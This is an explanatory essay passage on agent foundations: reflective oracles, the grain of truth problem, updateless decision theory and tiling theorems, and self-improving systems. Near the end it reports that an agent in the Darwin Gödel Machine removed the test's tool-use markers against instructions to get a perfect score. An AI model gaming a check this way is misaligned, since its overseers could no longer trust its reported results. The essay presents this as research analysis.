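Averaged over all possible outcomes of the simulations, this probability is more than ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. So the agent calls O(E, ½) and takes the action it returns. The simulated world may contain other agents of the same kind, but each makes one call to the oracle and stops, so there is no endless loop.

In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. For the first player, heads is worth b and tails 1 − b, so its program outputs 1 with probability b. For the second, heads is worth 1 − a and tails a, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were more than ½, the first player would always choose heads, the second would then always choose tails, and b would be 0. If b were less than ½, the same reasoning would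 make b equal to 1. So b is ½, and by a similar argument so is a.

The general theorem is that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. So in games with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and want to pick the same side. One reflective oracle sends them both left, another sends them both right, and a third makes both choose at random. The drivers' reasoning doesn't favour any of these outcomes over the others, and if they used different oracles, they might crash.

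As in Vingean reflection, each player in matching pennies knows that the other chooses optimally but cannot predict its move, even though each knows the other's program. But the players are unpredictable only because heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them, whereas Deep Blue was unpredictable because it could find better moves than its programmers could.

### The grain of truth problem

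Unlike the players discussed so far, players who don't have each other's code have to learn from experience. A Bayesian player starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponent might be using, revises them after every round, and plays the best response to its current beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if such players repeat a known game forever, they eventually come as close as you like to playing a Nash equilibrium, provided each player's initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the other's actual strategy.

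The condition is hard to meet because the opponent also plays a best response to its own beliefs. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One class of strategies consists of those that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. For instance, a player who is sure that the opponent will first defect in round 10 should defect from round 9. This changes if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which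 cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected might then do well to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the class does this. Adding the missing strategy changes what players should believe, which can change their best responses again.

Considering all computable strategies doesn't work either, because the best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable. Leike and colleagues write that a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful than its environment", whereas Vingean reflection requires an agent to reason about one more powerful than itself.

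Their solution is the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. It contains every computable strategy, and it also contains the players who reason about it:

1. A program can list all the programs that use the oracle. If some of them might never choose a move, the oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities, so each program gives a complete strategy.
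2. A program with the oracle can average the predictions of everything on the list, giving each strategy some weight. The average serves as a player's beliefs.
3. A program with the oracle can find the best response to those beliefs by comparing actions, as in matching pennies. So the best response is in the class too.

When the game itself is unknown, players can fail to learn to play well even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. For example, two players might not know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But if each starts out almost certain that departing from its routine would mean never being rewarded again, neither will risk it, so neither will learn that the belief is false. Leike and colleagues solve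 this with *Thompson sampling*. A player picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then tends to 1.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version, in which the game is known and the players are purely Bayesian. They supplied a solution and explained why it does not conflict with a well-known impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. Foster and Young add a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, so heads and tails are almost never worth exactly the same. Rational players then stop randomising, and either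 they become predictable, so the opponent can exploit them, or they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can choose probabilities for programs that never stop so as to make the two values exactly equal. The reply is correct, but it means that the players randomise only because the oracle adjusts their beliefs to produce exact ties.

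### Approaching the oracle by computation

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could even estimate how often the oracle answers 1 to any given question, the contrary program could run that calculation on the question about itself and output the less likely answer. Its output would then no longer be random, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, which is impossible.

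But Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. A program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's probabilities, although it can never determine how close they are. At stage k, it considers only the first k questions, runs the programs involved for at most k steps, and looks for answer probabilities, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, that do not yet break the oracle's rules. If it later finds that no refinement of these works, it goes back and tries others. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so its guesses for every answer converge. Wyeth and colleagues extended this result from outputs of 0 and 1 to any finite set of symbols, so it directly covers games with more than two actions.

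### Agents that predict themselves

The Bayesian players above form beliefs about the rest of the world and plan their own actions separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that also predict their own actions, as part of the same world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, whereas two players at a Nash equilibrium would both defect. The paper therefore defines new kinds of equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best given its beliefs about how its own behaviour and everyone else's are connected.

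They prove that a reflective oracle also solves the grain of truth problem for these agents, and they propose another device, the *reflective universal inductor*. It predicts by averaging over all programs of a certain kind that can consult it, usually with more weight on simpler programs. Its oracle answers questions about this average, such as whether it gives the next symbol a probability above 0.6 of being 1. Programs that never stop add nothing to its predictions, whereas a reflective oracle fills in their missing probabilities arbitrarily. But all the agents must start with the same prior probabilities, and each can make only a limited number of calls to the oracle per action, so they can only approximate the best plan, looking a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents still approach one of the new equilibria if they look further ahead over time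 and their errors shrink to zero.

An agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead has to predict what it will do later, and may not trust itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island. Suppose that arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0. If the swimmer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will choose to sink once in the water, jumping in is worth only 0.8, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum.

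Wyeth hoped to show that an agent that is nearly certain of continuing to follow its own decision rule will act nearly optimally. He presented this as a theorem, but according to a later note in the post, the theorem is broken and probably untrue as stated, because the agent may undervalue actions that it does not take. Suppose the swimmer is 99% sure that it follows its rule, and under that rule it stays put. To consider jumping in, it has to suppose that it is not following the rule, so its 99% confidence gives it no reason to expect that it will swim. Meulemans and colleagues proved that looking a fixed number of steps ahead can go wrong permanently, even when the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

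An agent could avoid the swimmer's problem by planning all its later actions now and assuming that it will carry them out. But some agents have good reason to doubt that they will. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its memory and make it misbehave. If it always assumed that it would follow its plan, it would keep going back into those rooms, intending each time to behave properly.

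### What equality leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that it removes the difference in ability that makes Vingean reflection hard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the other Bayesian agents in the class as "of equal power". They also have unlimited time. As MIRI points out, agents based on reflective oracles are logically omniscient, so in the envelope bet they would already know the digit of π. The results show that ideal reasoners can model one another without contradiction, but not how a weaker mind should reason about a stronger one.

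If one of the agents loses the oracle, its hypotheses no longer include the others. A Bayesian agent in this position is still guaranteed that its predictions will not be much worse overall than those of any hypothesis it considers. If it gave a hypothesis an initial probability of 1/1024, its total logarithmic loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 10 bits. But if every hypothesis is wrong, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may not match how often the predicted events happen.

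Defenders of reflective oracles make more modest claims than the objection assumes. Wyeth considers the oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, and agrees that theory must eventually move beyond them. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest that the idealisation can help separate the difficulties caused by an agent's limited computing power from those caused by its being part of the world it reasons about. Matching pennies supports this, since the players could not predict each other even with unlimited computing power, and the oracle removed the contradiction without weakening either player.

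Real machines can approximate a limit-computable oracle, but this does not explain why they would all approximate the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. The assumption is natural for a single agent that predicts itself, and they speculate that it may also suit members of a common culture. For example, drivers from the same country share a convention about which side of the road to use, but machines built by different companies may have no shared convention.

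## Trusting choices one has not yet made

An agent usually knows the rule by which its later self will choose, though it does not know this about a stranger. If the rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, the agent may be able to trust the choice without knowing what it will be. Demski and colleagues turn this idea into theorems in *Understanding Trust*. Their agents weigh probabilities instead of searching for proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them. The theorems are also about actions, whereas logical induction's guarantee of self-trust covers only beliefs.

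Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two can be separate agents or the same agent at different moments, and a design tiles if an agent built to it trusts its later selves. Under the same definition, a person who trusts a machine does not want to reprogram it, and a machine that trusts its operators does not interfere when they come to switch it off. Whether one agent trusts another depends on which modifications are possible. Someone who can change only the colour of a robot's casing may be content to leave it alone, and would then count as trusting the robot even if they think its program is dangerous.

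### Why good choosers can distrust themselves

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying costs you $10 and gains you nothing. An agent that updates its probabilities when it sees heads will refuse to pay. Before the toss, it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays, so it does not trust its later self.

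*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent judges every action by the probabilities it had before it observed anything, so even after seeing heads it gives tails its original probability, and it pays. Such an agent seems to have no reason to restrict its own later choices. But Demski, writing *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* in August 2024, still knew of no tiling theorem for the theory.

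The theory has two versions. A *policy* specifies a response to every observation the agent might make. Version 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, taking the policy π that maximises

E[u | my policy is π],

where u is the agent's utility. Version 1.0 considers only the observation in front of it, and chooses the action a that maximises

E[u | I respond to this observation with a].

Dai replaced version 1.0 because it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if the two presses differ. If it assigns probability q to having pressed red on its first turn, pressing red now is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red therefore looks better whenever q is above ⅔. Version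 1.1 compares complete policies, so it presses green both times.

### Two theorems that assume too much

Demski and colleagues model a self-modifying action as one that forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. In their model, each of these actions has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to.

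Their theorem for version 1.1 assumes *policy fairness*, which means that the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair in this sense, because they can walk another way, but one that punishes them for running on a program written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. The theorem needs some assumption like this because an unfair world could punish an agent just for staying as it is.

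The proof replaces any policy that involves self-modification with one that behaves the same way without it. For example, instead of soldering its steering in the morning so that it turns left in the afternoon, the robot can pretend to solder and then turn left anyway. The behaviour is the same, so by policy fairness the value is too. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly better than every policy without self-modification. The two may still tie, so the designers of a real agent would have to make sure that it does not modify itself when doing so is no better.

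This theorem has little bearing on trust, because in version 1.1, as in backward induction, the later self has nothing left to decide. Version 1.0 is more realistic, since it works out each response when the time comes. But an agent with a coordination problem like the button problem may have good reason to turn itself into version 1.1. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's successive moments as players in a game, and gives an example in which they keep punishing one another and none can do better by being the only one to stop.

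The first theorem for version 1.0 therefore adds an assumption called *policy coordination*: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its responses, judged singly, is at least as good as the agent's actual response. The buttons violate this, because green both times is the better policy but green can look worse on a single turn. With the assumption, the proof has three steps:

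1. Take the agent's actual policy and replace any self-modification in it with behaviour that looks the same. By policy fairness, the new policy is just as good.
2. By policy coordination, each response in the new policy is at least as good as the actual response.
3. The new policy contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this either. The agent trusts itself because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and the proof does not use any information about how the agent makes those decisions.

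### Trust that comes from knowing the rule

Their third theorem, again for version 1.0, makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose a delivery robot can charge its battery in the morning, pretend to solder its steering, or really solder it so as to force its choice of road in the afternoon. If it worked out the expected utility of each combination that leaves its program alone, it would get these figures:

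| Morning action | Coast road in the afternoon | Hill road in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 6 | 9 |
| Pretend to solder | 5 | 8 |

The theorem allows only simple self-modifications. Each one changes a single response, and it cannot force the agent to modify itself again. The proof then runs as follows, with the name of each further assumption in brackets:

1. Soldering the steering to force the hill road is worth the same as pretending to solder and taking the hill road anyway, which is 8 (*fine-grained fairness*).
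2. This cannot be more than the value of the best combination in the table, which is 9.
3. Suppose the robot knows only that it will take the road that belongs to the best combination, whichever road that is. It still expects at least 9 from the best morning action (*faith in joint argmax*; the argmax is the option that gives the highest value).
4. The road that belongs to the best combination is also the road that rates best when judged by itself (*action coordination*).
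5. The robot knows that it will take the road that rates best by itself, so it learns nothing from supposing that it will (*knowledge of decision procedure*).
6. The best morning action without self-modification is therefore already worth at least 9, and the robot has no reason to solder.

If the robot did not trust its later choice, it might decide differently. If it thought it was equally likely to take either road, charging the battery would be worth 7.5 and soldering the steering to force the hill road would be worth 8, so it would solder the steering.

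Demski and colleagues count only this third theorem as Vingean. The robot is certain that it will follow its rule in the afternoon, but the proof does not require it to know which road the rule will select. Its reason for leaving its later self alone depends on the rule that self will use to decide.

The robot judges its later choices by its own utilities and its original probabilities, so a robot with a harmful goal would trust itself for the same reasons. The theorem therefore does not show that the robot's decisions are good by anyone else's standard.

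### Is the best-rated action a good one?

Most of the work in this proof is done by faith in joint argmax. An appendix to *Understanding Trust* uses a simpler version about a single later choice, called *faith in argmax*:

E[u | I take the best-rated action] ≥ the highest value of E[u | I take a], for any action a.

In words, if you learn only that you will take whichever action you rate best, you should expect at least as much value as from the best action you can name now. A rating is only an estimate of what an action is worth, so this is more than the truism that the best-rated action has the highest rating.

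Suppose you have two moves, each worth either 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. If you name a move now, you get 0.5 on average, and a random chooser does the same. A perfect chooser gets 1 unless both moves are worth 0, which averages 0.75. A chooser whose ratings are reversed gets 1 only if both moves are worth 1, which averages 0.25. All three choosers can truthfully say that they will take the move their procedure selects. Faith in argmax holds for the perfect chooser and, just barely, for the random one. It fails for the reversed chooser because you would do better to pick a move yourself. Total trust in an expert excludes the reversed chooser for the same reason.

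An agent that maximises expected utility can fail to satisfy this assumption. Appel gives an example in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. An agent plays matching pennies against a predictor that always foresees its move. After each loss, the agent works out that the other move would have won. It eventually rates heads at 0.5 and tails at 0.5, but rates "whatever I choose" at 0 because it has noticed that it always loses. By those figures, it should prefer naming a move now to leaving the choice to its later self. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction avoids this, because it rates heads, tails and "whatever I choose" all at 0.

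Errors in the ratings are a more ordinary cause of failure. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the *optimiser's curse*. If you estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, you will tend to be disappointed, even if your estimates are right on average. This happens because an option is more likely to get the highest estimate if you have overestimated it.

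Suppose a player has one familiar move, which it knows is worth 0.6, and ten unfamiliar moves, each worth 0.5. Its rating of each unfamiliar move is independently either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of the ten is rated 0.7 is 1023/1024, so the player almost always picks an unfamiliar move and gets 0.5. Faith in argmax fails here, because the player would have done better by naming the familiar move in advance. If it knew this about itself, it would want to force its later self to play that move. If it had only the ten unfamiliar moves, it would still almost always expect 0.7 and get 0.5, but naming one of them in advance would do no better. The curse therefore undermines self-trust only when the errors draw the agent away from a better option.

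Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and adjust it towards what you expected beforehand. In the example, the player should correct both 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5, and would then choose the familiar move. An agent that corrects all its estimates properly should not expect disappointment. But this requires knowing how large its errors tend to be, and a bounded reasoner may have little idea of that for actions unlike any it has taken before.

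Better estimates may not be enough for an agent that changes itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that judge proposed modifications by a proxy for the true objective. It shows that the true score can fall even if the agent's goals stay the same. The paper attributes this failure to self-reference, not statistical error. It finds that a better proxy cannot remove the problem, but that limiting the agent to a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation of each can remove it.

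### How much the agent has to know in advance

Faith in argmax is a stronger condition in the theorem than in the example with two moves. In the example, you compared your later choice with the ratings you could give now. The theorem uses the same probabilities throughout, so the ratings on the right-hand side are the ones the agent's calculation will produce, whether or not it has finished. If the calculation will rate one of the moves at 1, the agent must already expect at least 1 from its choice, even though a sensible agent that had not yet done the calculation would expect 0.75.

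Demski and colleagues point this out, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and calling it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The robot does not have to predict which road it will take, but its estimate of the result has to be as good as if it could. This is a serious weakness in a theory of Vingean reflection, because an amateur can expect Deep Blue to win without being able to judge accurately how good its next move will be.

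They also acknowledge that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own expectations. Christiano's reflection principle might make this reasoning consistent, but no program can compute the probabilities it describes. The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expect future work will be able to relax them considerably, though not completely for agents that learn. An agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it cannot learn from experience whether such changes are good.

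*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds a different limit, which concerns how much data a learner needs. A learner can generalise reliably from limited data only if the family of predictors it chooses from is not too flexible. If the learner can rewrite itself, this condition applies to the whole family it could reach by rewriting. If the flexibility of that family has no bound, a series of changes that each seem reasonable can leave the learner with too little data to generalise reliably.

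### Agents that have not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues propose repairing the theory by building it around *computational uncertainty*, an agent's uncertainty about the results of calculations it has not done. They start from logical induction, but updateless decision theory does not fit it easily, because an updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn", and describes a compromise in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence.

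In *Understanding Trust*, the agent would instead behave as if it had updated whenever its original probabilities favour doing so. In a variant of the coin game, for example, the coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor lets you watch some practice tosses before the toss that counts. Suppose that after tails it asks whether you would have paid after heads *given the practice tosses you saw*. You should then use those tosses to estimate the chance of heads, h, and pay if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, that is, if h is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you did see and pay, as you would with a fair coin. In both cases, an updateless agent with good original probabilities gets the answer right without any special instruction to update. Demski and colleagues want the same to be true of what an agent learns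 by thinking.

For this, they need to say what the agent observes when it only thinks. Their answer is its complete list of beliefs. But on any day a logical inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those prices is longer than any sentence it has priced, so it has no price for that one. Sam Eisenstat suggested adding rules for the prices of such long sentences. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's complete price list will be Q, its price for any sentence should be the price in Q. Today's price must also exactly equal the price the agent expects tomorrow, a condition that ordinary logical inductors meet only approximately. Under these rules, each day's thinking counts as an ordinary update on new evidence.

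These rules are not strong enough. An agent could satisfy them while being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, so it would have considered every actual change impossible. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions, for example that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. They conjecture that some set of conditions like these would support a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

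### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

The theorems in *Understanding Trust* also simplify by treating self-modifications as a separate class of actions that are certain to work. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski's next paper, "Communication & Trust" (2025), instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as driving through a flood might damage a robot's circuits. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. In notes posted under the name abramdemski (2025), Demski traces the paper to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of an updateless agent could communicate.

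*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the best-rated action. It lets the agent's expectation fall short of the required value by some amount ε and shows that the agent then prefers self-modification by at most ε. If the robot expected charging its battery to yield 8.9 instead of 9, no self-modification could look better by more than 0.1. Errors about which action is best, and about whether the agent will follow its rule, add to this amount but do not multiply it.

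The paper then shows how the errors can shrink with experience. The agent faces the same choices repeatedly, tests claims about what each combination of actions will earn, and stops relying on claims that prove false. Under further assumptions about what it can learn, its average error tends to 0. The agent can therefore be unsure at first how good its best-rated action will be, which the original theorem did not allow.

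However, a low average error can hide large mistakes. If an agent's error were 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all other rounds, its average error over the first million rounds would be only 0.001, but the large errors would never stop. A low average may be acceptable for a robot that chooses between roads every day. It offers much less protection if a single mistake leads the agent to replace itself permanently, and it offers none to a parent agent that builds only one successor.

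The result also requires further assumptions about either the environment or the agent. One version assumes that the agent's action in one situation gives it no evidence about what it will do in another, and that one action is best in the first situation whatever the agent does in the second. Another version drops both conditions but requires the agent to explore by trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Because of fine-grained fairness, the agent can do this without actually modifying itself. For example, the robot can learn the value of soldering its steering to force the coast road by pretending to solder it and then taking that road.

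Appel had found exploration awkward for tiling. An agent that sometimes explores does not always take the action it rates best, so the argument for trusting it fails. Without exploration, however, its estimates for actions it never takes can become meaningless. In the later paper, exploration becomes so rare that the average loss from it disappears, but the agent must still try every combination, including any that would destroy it.

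## Testing in place of proof

People seldom prove that a method is sound before relying on it. A surgeon trusts an anaesthetist because of a long record of patients who woke up safely, and has no proof about how the anaesthetist thinks. Löb's theorem does not prevent this kind of trust. So the Löbian obstacle may be specific to one formalism, and an agent could avoid it by judging its successors on their results.

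### Trust based on a record

Paul Christiano, who helped find the reflection principle for probabilities, makes the fullest case for this view in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Suppose agent A is deciding whether to create agent B, which has the same goals. A can estimate how well things would go if B existed, as it would any other quantity. If A estimates such things as well as people do, its estimates will not be predictably too high or too low, so it will give B's existence the right weight. A does not need an axiom that its own reasoning is sound. Christiano argues that people have no such axiom and trust themselves only as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy.

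Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgement as strong evidence, like the judgement of a wise colleague, but let other evidence override it. If the agent learns both that it gave a claim a probability of 49% and that the claim is true, it should believe the claim.

One of Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewers sided with Christiano and expected no serious trouble for "probabilistic reasoners who use the same kinds of evidence that humans use". Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, mostly agreed, since people do more or less trust themselves, but he wanted a theory that explained how they manage it. He rejected another reviewer's suggestion that agents would escape the problem by using rules of thumb. He argued that if the rules approximate a kind of reasoning that would fail, the approximation will probably fail too. The procrastination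 paradox supports his argument, because it also affects agents that act on probabilities instead of proofs.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests that an agent can believe its logic is sound without having this as an axiom, and so can delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power. According to a reply to the post, the agent can then trust subordinates that use the logic, but not those that also hold the extra belief, so it still cannot trust itself. This objection is weaker if the extra belief rests on a track record, because a track record can cover everything an agent does, including its habit of trusting track records.

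Suppose a machine has rewritten itself 1,000 times without harm. If each rewrite had an independent 0.3% chance of going wrong, a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). So the record is only moderately good evidence against a failure rate that would give the machine about a 95% chance of at least one harmful rewrite in its next 1,000.

Christiano replies that the number of important changes will be much smaller. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system almost 14 times as efficient (1.3¹⁰), by which time its earlier work on design is obsolete. He therefore thinks even an extreme case would involve only tens of changes. If each change has a one in a thousand chance of failing, as in Yudkowsky's argument for proof, ten changes have a 99% chance of all succeeding, compared with 37% for a thousand. The system loses little by holding small changes back until they add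 up to 30%, since it meanwhile works at no less than 77% (1/1.3) of the speed it could have had.

If a package contains a hundred changes, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a fault, it has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one fault, so packaging changes together does not in itself make them safer. Christiano answers that faults in related changes tend to occur together and that most faults are easy to notice. A dangerous fault would have to change the program's goal and hide that change while leaving the program working almost as intended. The old version can monitor the new one as it runs, and several separate monitoring systems are unlikely to all miss the same fault.

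This argument is good for faults that show up during testing but weaker for situations that nobody has tested. A dam controller that has handled twenty years of ordinary rain has no record of handling an earthquake. The argument is weaker still for changes that cannot be undone, because a machine destroyed by its first bad rewrite of itself will have a perfect record until then, however reckless its methods.

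An agent that doesn't use formal proofs can also have good reason to distrust its successor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself has much the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. Salib expects such systems to avoid improving themselves, though some might not recognise the danger and others might find a way to remove it. These reasons do not depend on Löb's theorem, so abandoning formal proofs would not solve the parent's problem.

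### What learning theory can guarantee

Learning theory studies mathematically how well an algorithm can do in an environment it does not know in advance. It often measures this by *regret*, the difference between the reward the algorithm gets and the reward it would have got had it known the environment from the start. If an algorithm's average regret always shrank to zero, an agent might treat rewriting itself as one more action whose effects it could learn. On this view, learning theory already covers self-improvement, and no special theory of self-trust is needed.

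Vanessa Kosoy's research programme aims to build a general theory of intelligent agents from guarantees of this kind. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) explains that the existing guarantees are not enough, because they usually assume that the agent can recover from anything it does. This assumption rules out what Kosoy calls *traps*, which are actions with irreversible bad effects.

Suppose a machine has to install one of two permanent replacements, A or B. One will earn 1 point a day and the other nothing, and the machine has no idea which is which. If it picks A with probability p, its expected regret after T days is

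(1 − p)T if A is the good one, and pT if B is.

Whatever p is, at least one of these is T/2 or more, so the machine cannot guarantee an average regret below half a point a day. If the choice were reversible, the machine could try A for a day and switch to B if A earned nothing. It would then lose at most 1 point in total, so its average regret would approach zero as T grows.

Learning can be slow even without traps. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent has to enter a password and finds out only after the last digit whether it was right. A password of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possibilities, so the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average to learn only 20 bits of information. If a partly correct design gives as little feedback as a partly correct password, trial and error could take far too long to find a better design.

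The usual guarantees also assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the agent considers. The agent has to be able to calculate with each hypothesis, so its hypotheses are generally simpler than the agent, but a world that contains a better reasoner is not simpler than the agent. The agents with reflective oracles avoided this difficulty, but only because they all shared one oracle that no program can compute.

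One way Kosoy proposes to deal with traps is for an agent to begin with actions it knows to be safe and use what it learns from them to find others. The agent would then do nearly as well as the best policy that uses only the safe actions it can discover this way. This rule is sensible for a machine that rewrites itself, but it rules out any improvement whose safety the machine cannot establish from smaller steps.

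Another proposal is a *metacognitive agent*, which can run programs internally and learn from their outputs. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computation by trial and error even if many mistakes in the outside world would be irreversible. It could then use what it has learned to plan better, and perhaps to improve how it learns. Unlike a logical inductor, which learns from theorems in whatever order they arrive, it would choose which programs to run. Kosoy presents this as a direction for research, and has not yet shown that such an agent can be both efficient and reliable.

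Kosoy does not think tests are enough, even though learning theory is about learning from data. She argues that without a theory, it is very hard to know whether results will carry over to new situations, larger systems or different designs. Her programme therefore supports replacing one theory of self-trust with another more than it supports having no theory at all.

### Two machines that rewrite themselves

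Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that switching now would yield more utility than carrying on. This standard is very hard to meet, even before considering the difficulties with Löb's theorem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version "remained elusive" until researchers had powerful agents based on language models.

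*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests. The machine keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats four steps:

1. It selects an agent from the archive, with a preference for high scorers.
2. That agent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the machine discards it.

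In the results published in May 2025, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model behind the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files.

These results show that a system can improve itself a good deal without proving anything about its own reasoning. A rewrite does not have to be an improvement, because a mediocre agent may have a better descendant. But the archive removes the hardest part of the parent's problem. If an agent is bad, the machine can go back to any of its ancestors, so the search contains no traps as long as the agents can affect only their test environment. Restoring an earlier version of a dam controller would not undo a flood it had already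 caused.

The tests also had a weakness. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their test relied on markers that the code printed whenever an agent used a tool. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, so the test could no longer detect false claims and gave it a perfect score. Christiano had argued that software faults are most dangerous when an adversary is looking for them, and that AI design generally has no adversary. But a search for high scores can find flaws in a test much as an adversary would. The researchers could still read the agent's code and see what it had done, as Christiano would expect when the gap in ability is small.

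Later systems extend the method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine takes account of an agent's whole *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The clade's record is closer to what a parent needs to know, since an agent can be good at programming but bad at producing better programmers. But a clade has a record only after its members exist, so this approach too works best when mistakes do little harm. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, instead of in a separate round of testing.

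### A top level that never changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that maintains its archive and selects parents, although the researchers suggest making this procedure modifiable in future. Perhaps every self-improving system should have a fixed top level like this, which approves changes to everything else. Because the top level would never be replaced, it would not need to trust a successor.

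Fallenstein and Soares's verifier, which checks proofs from an opaque suggester, could serve as such a top level. The Open Philanthropy reviewer who wanted to limit which components an agent may rewrite had a looser version in mind. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. He did not explain why in that reply, but the dam example suggests a likely reason. If the top level checks every order sent to the gates, it does not have to trust the planner. But if it lets a new planner operate the gates directly, it needs the soundness step again to establish that whatever the planner concludes will be safe.

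The same reviewer suggested using a long chain of weaker theories. Soares answered that MIRI had no actual arithmetical agents that would work once someone picked a large enough number. He said MIRI was studying the failure as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and a finite chain would avoid the failure without explaining it. This is a fair defence of the research, but in making it Soares concedes much of the practical point, since an engineer who needs a machine to last for fifty rewrites may be content with a chain of fifty theories.

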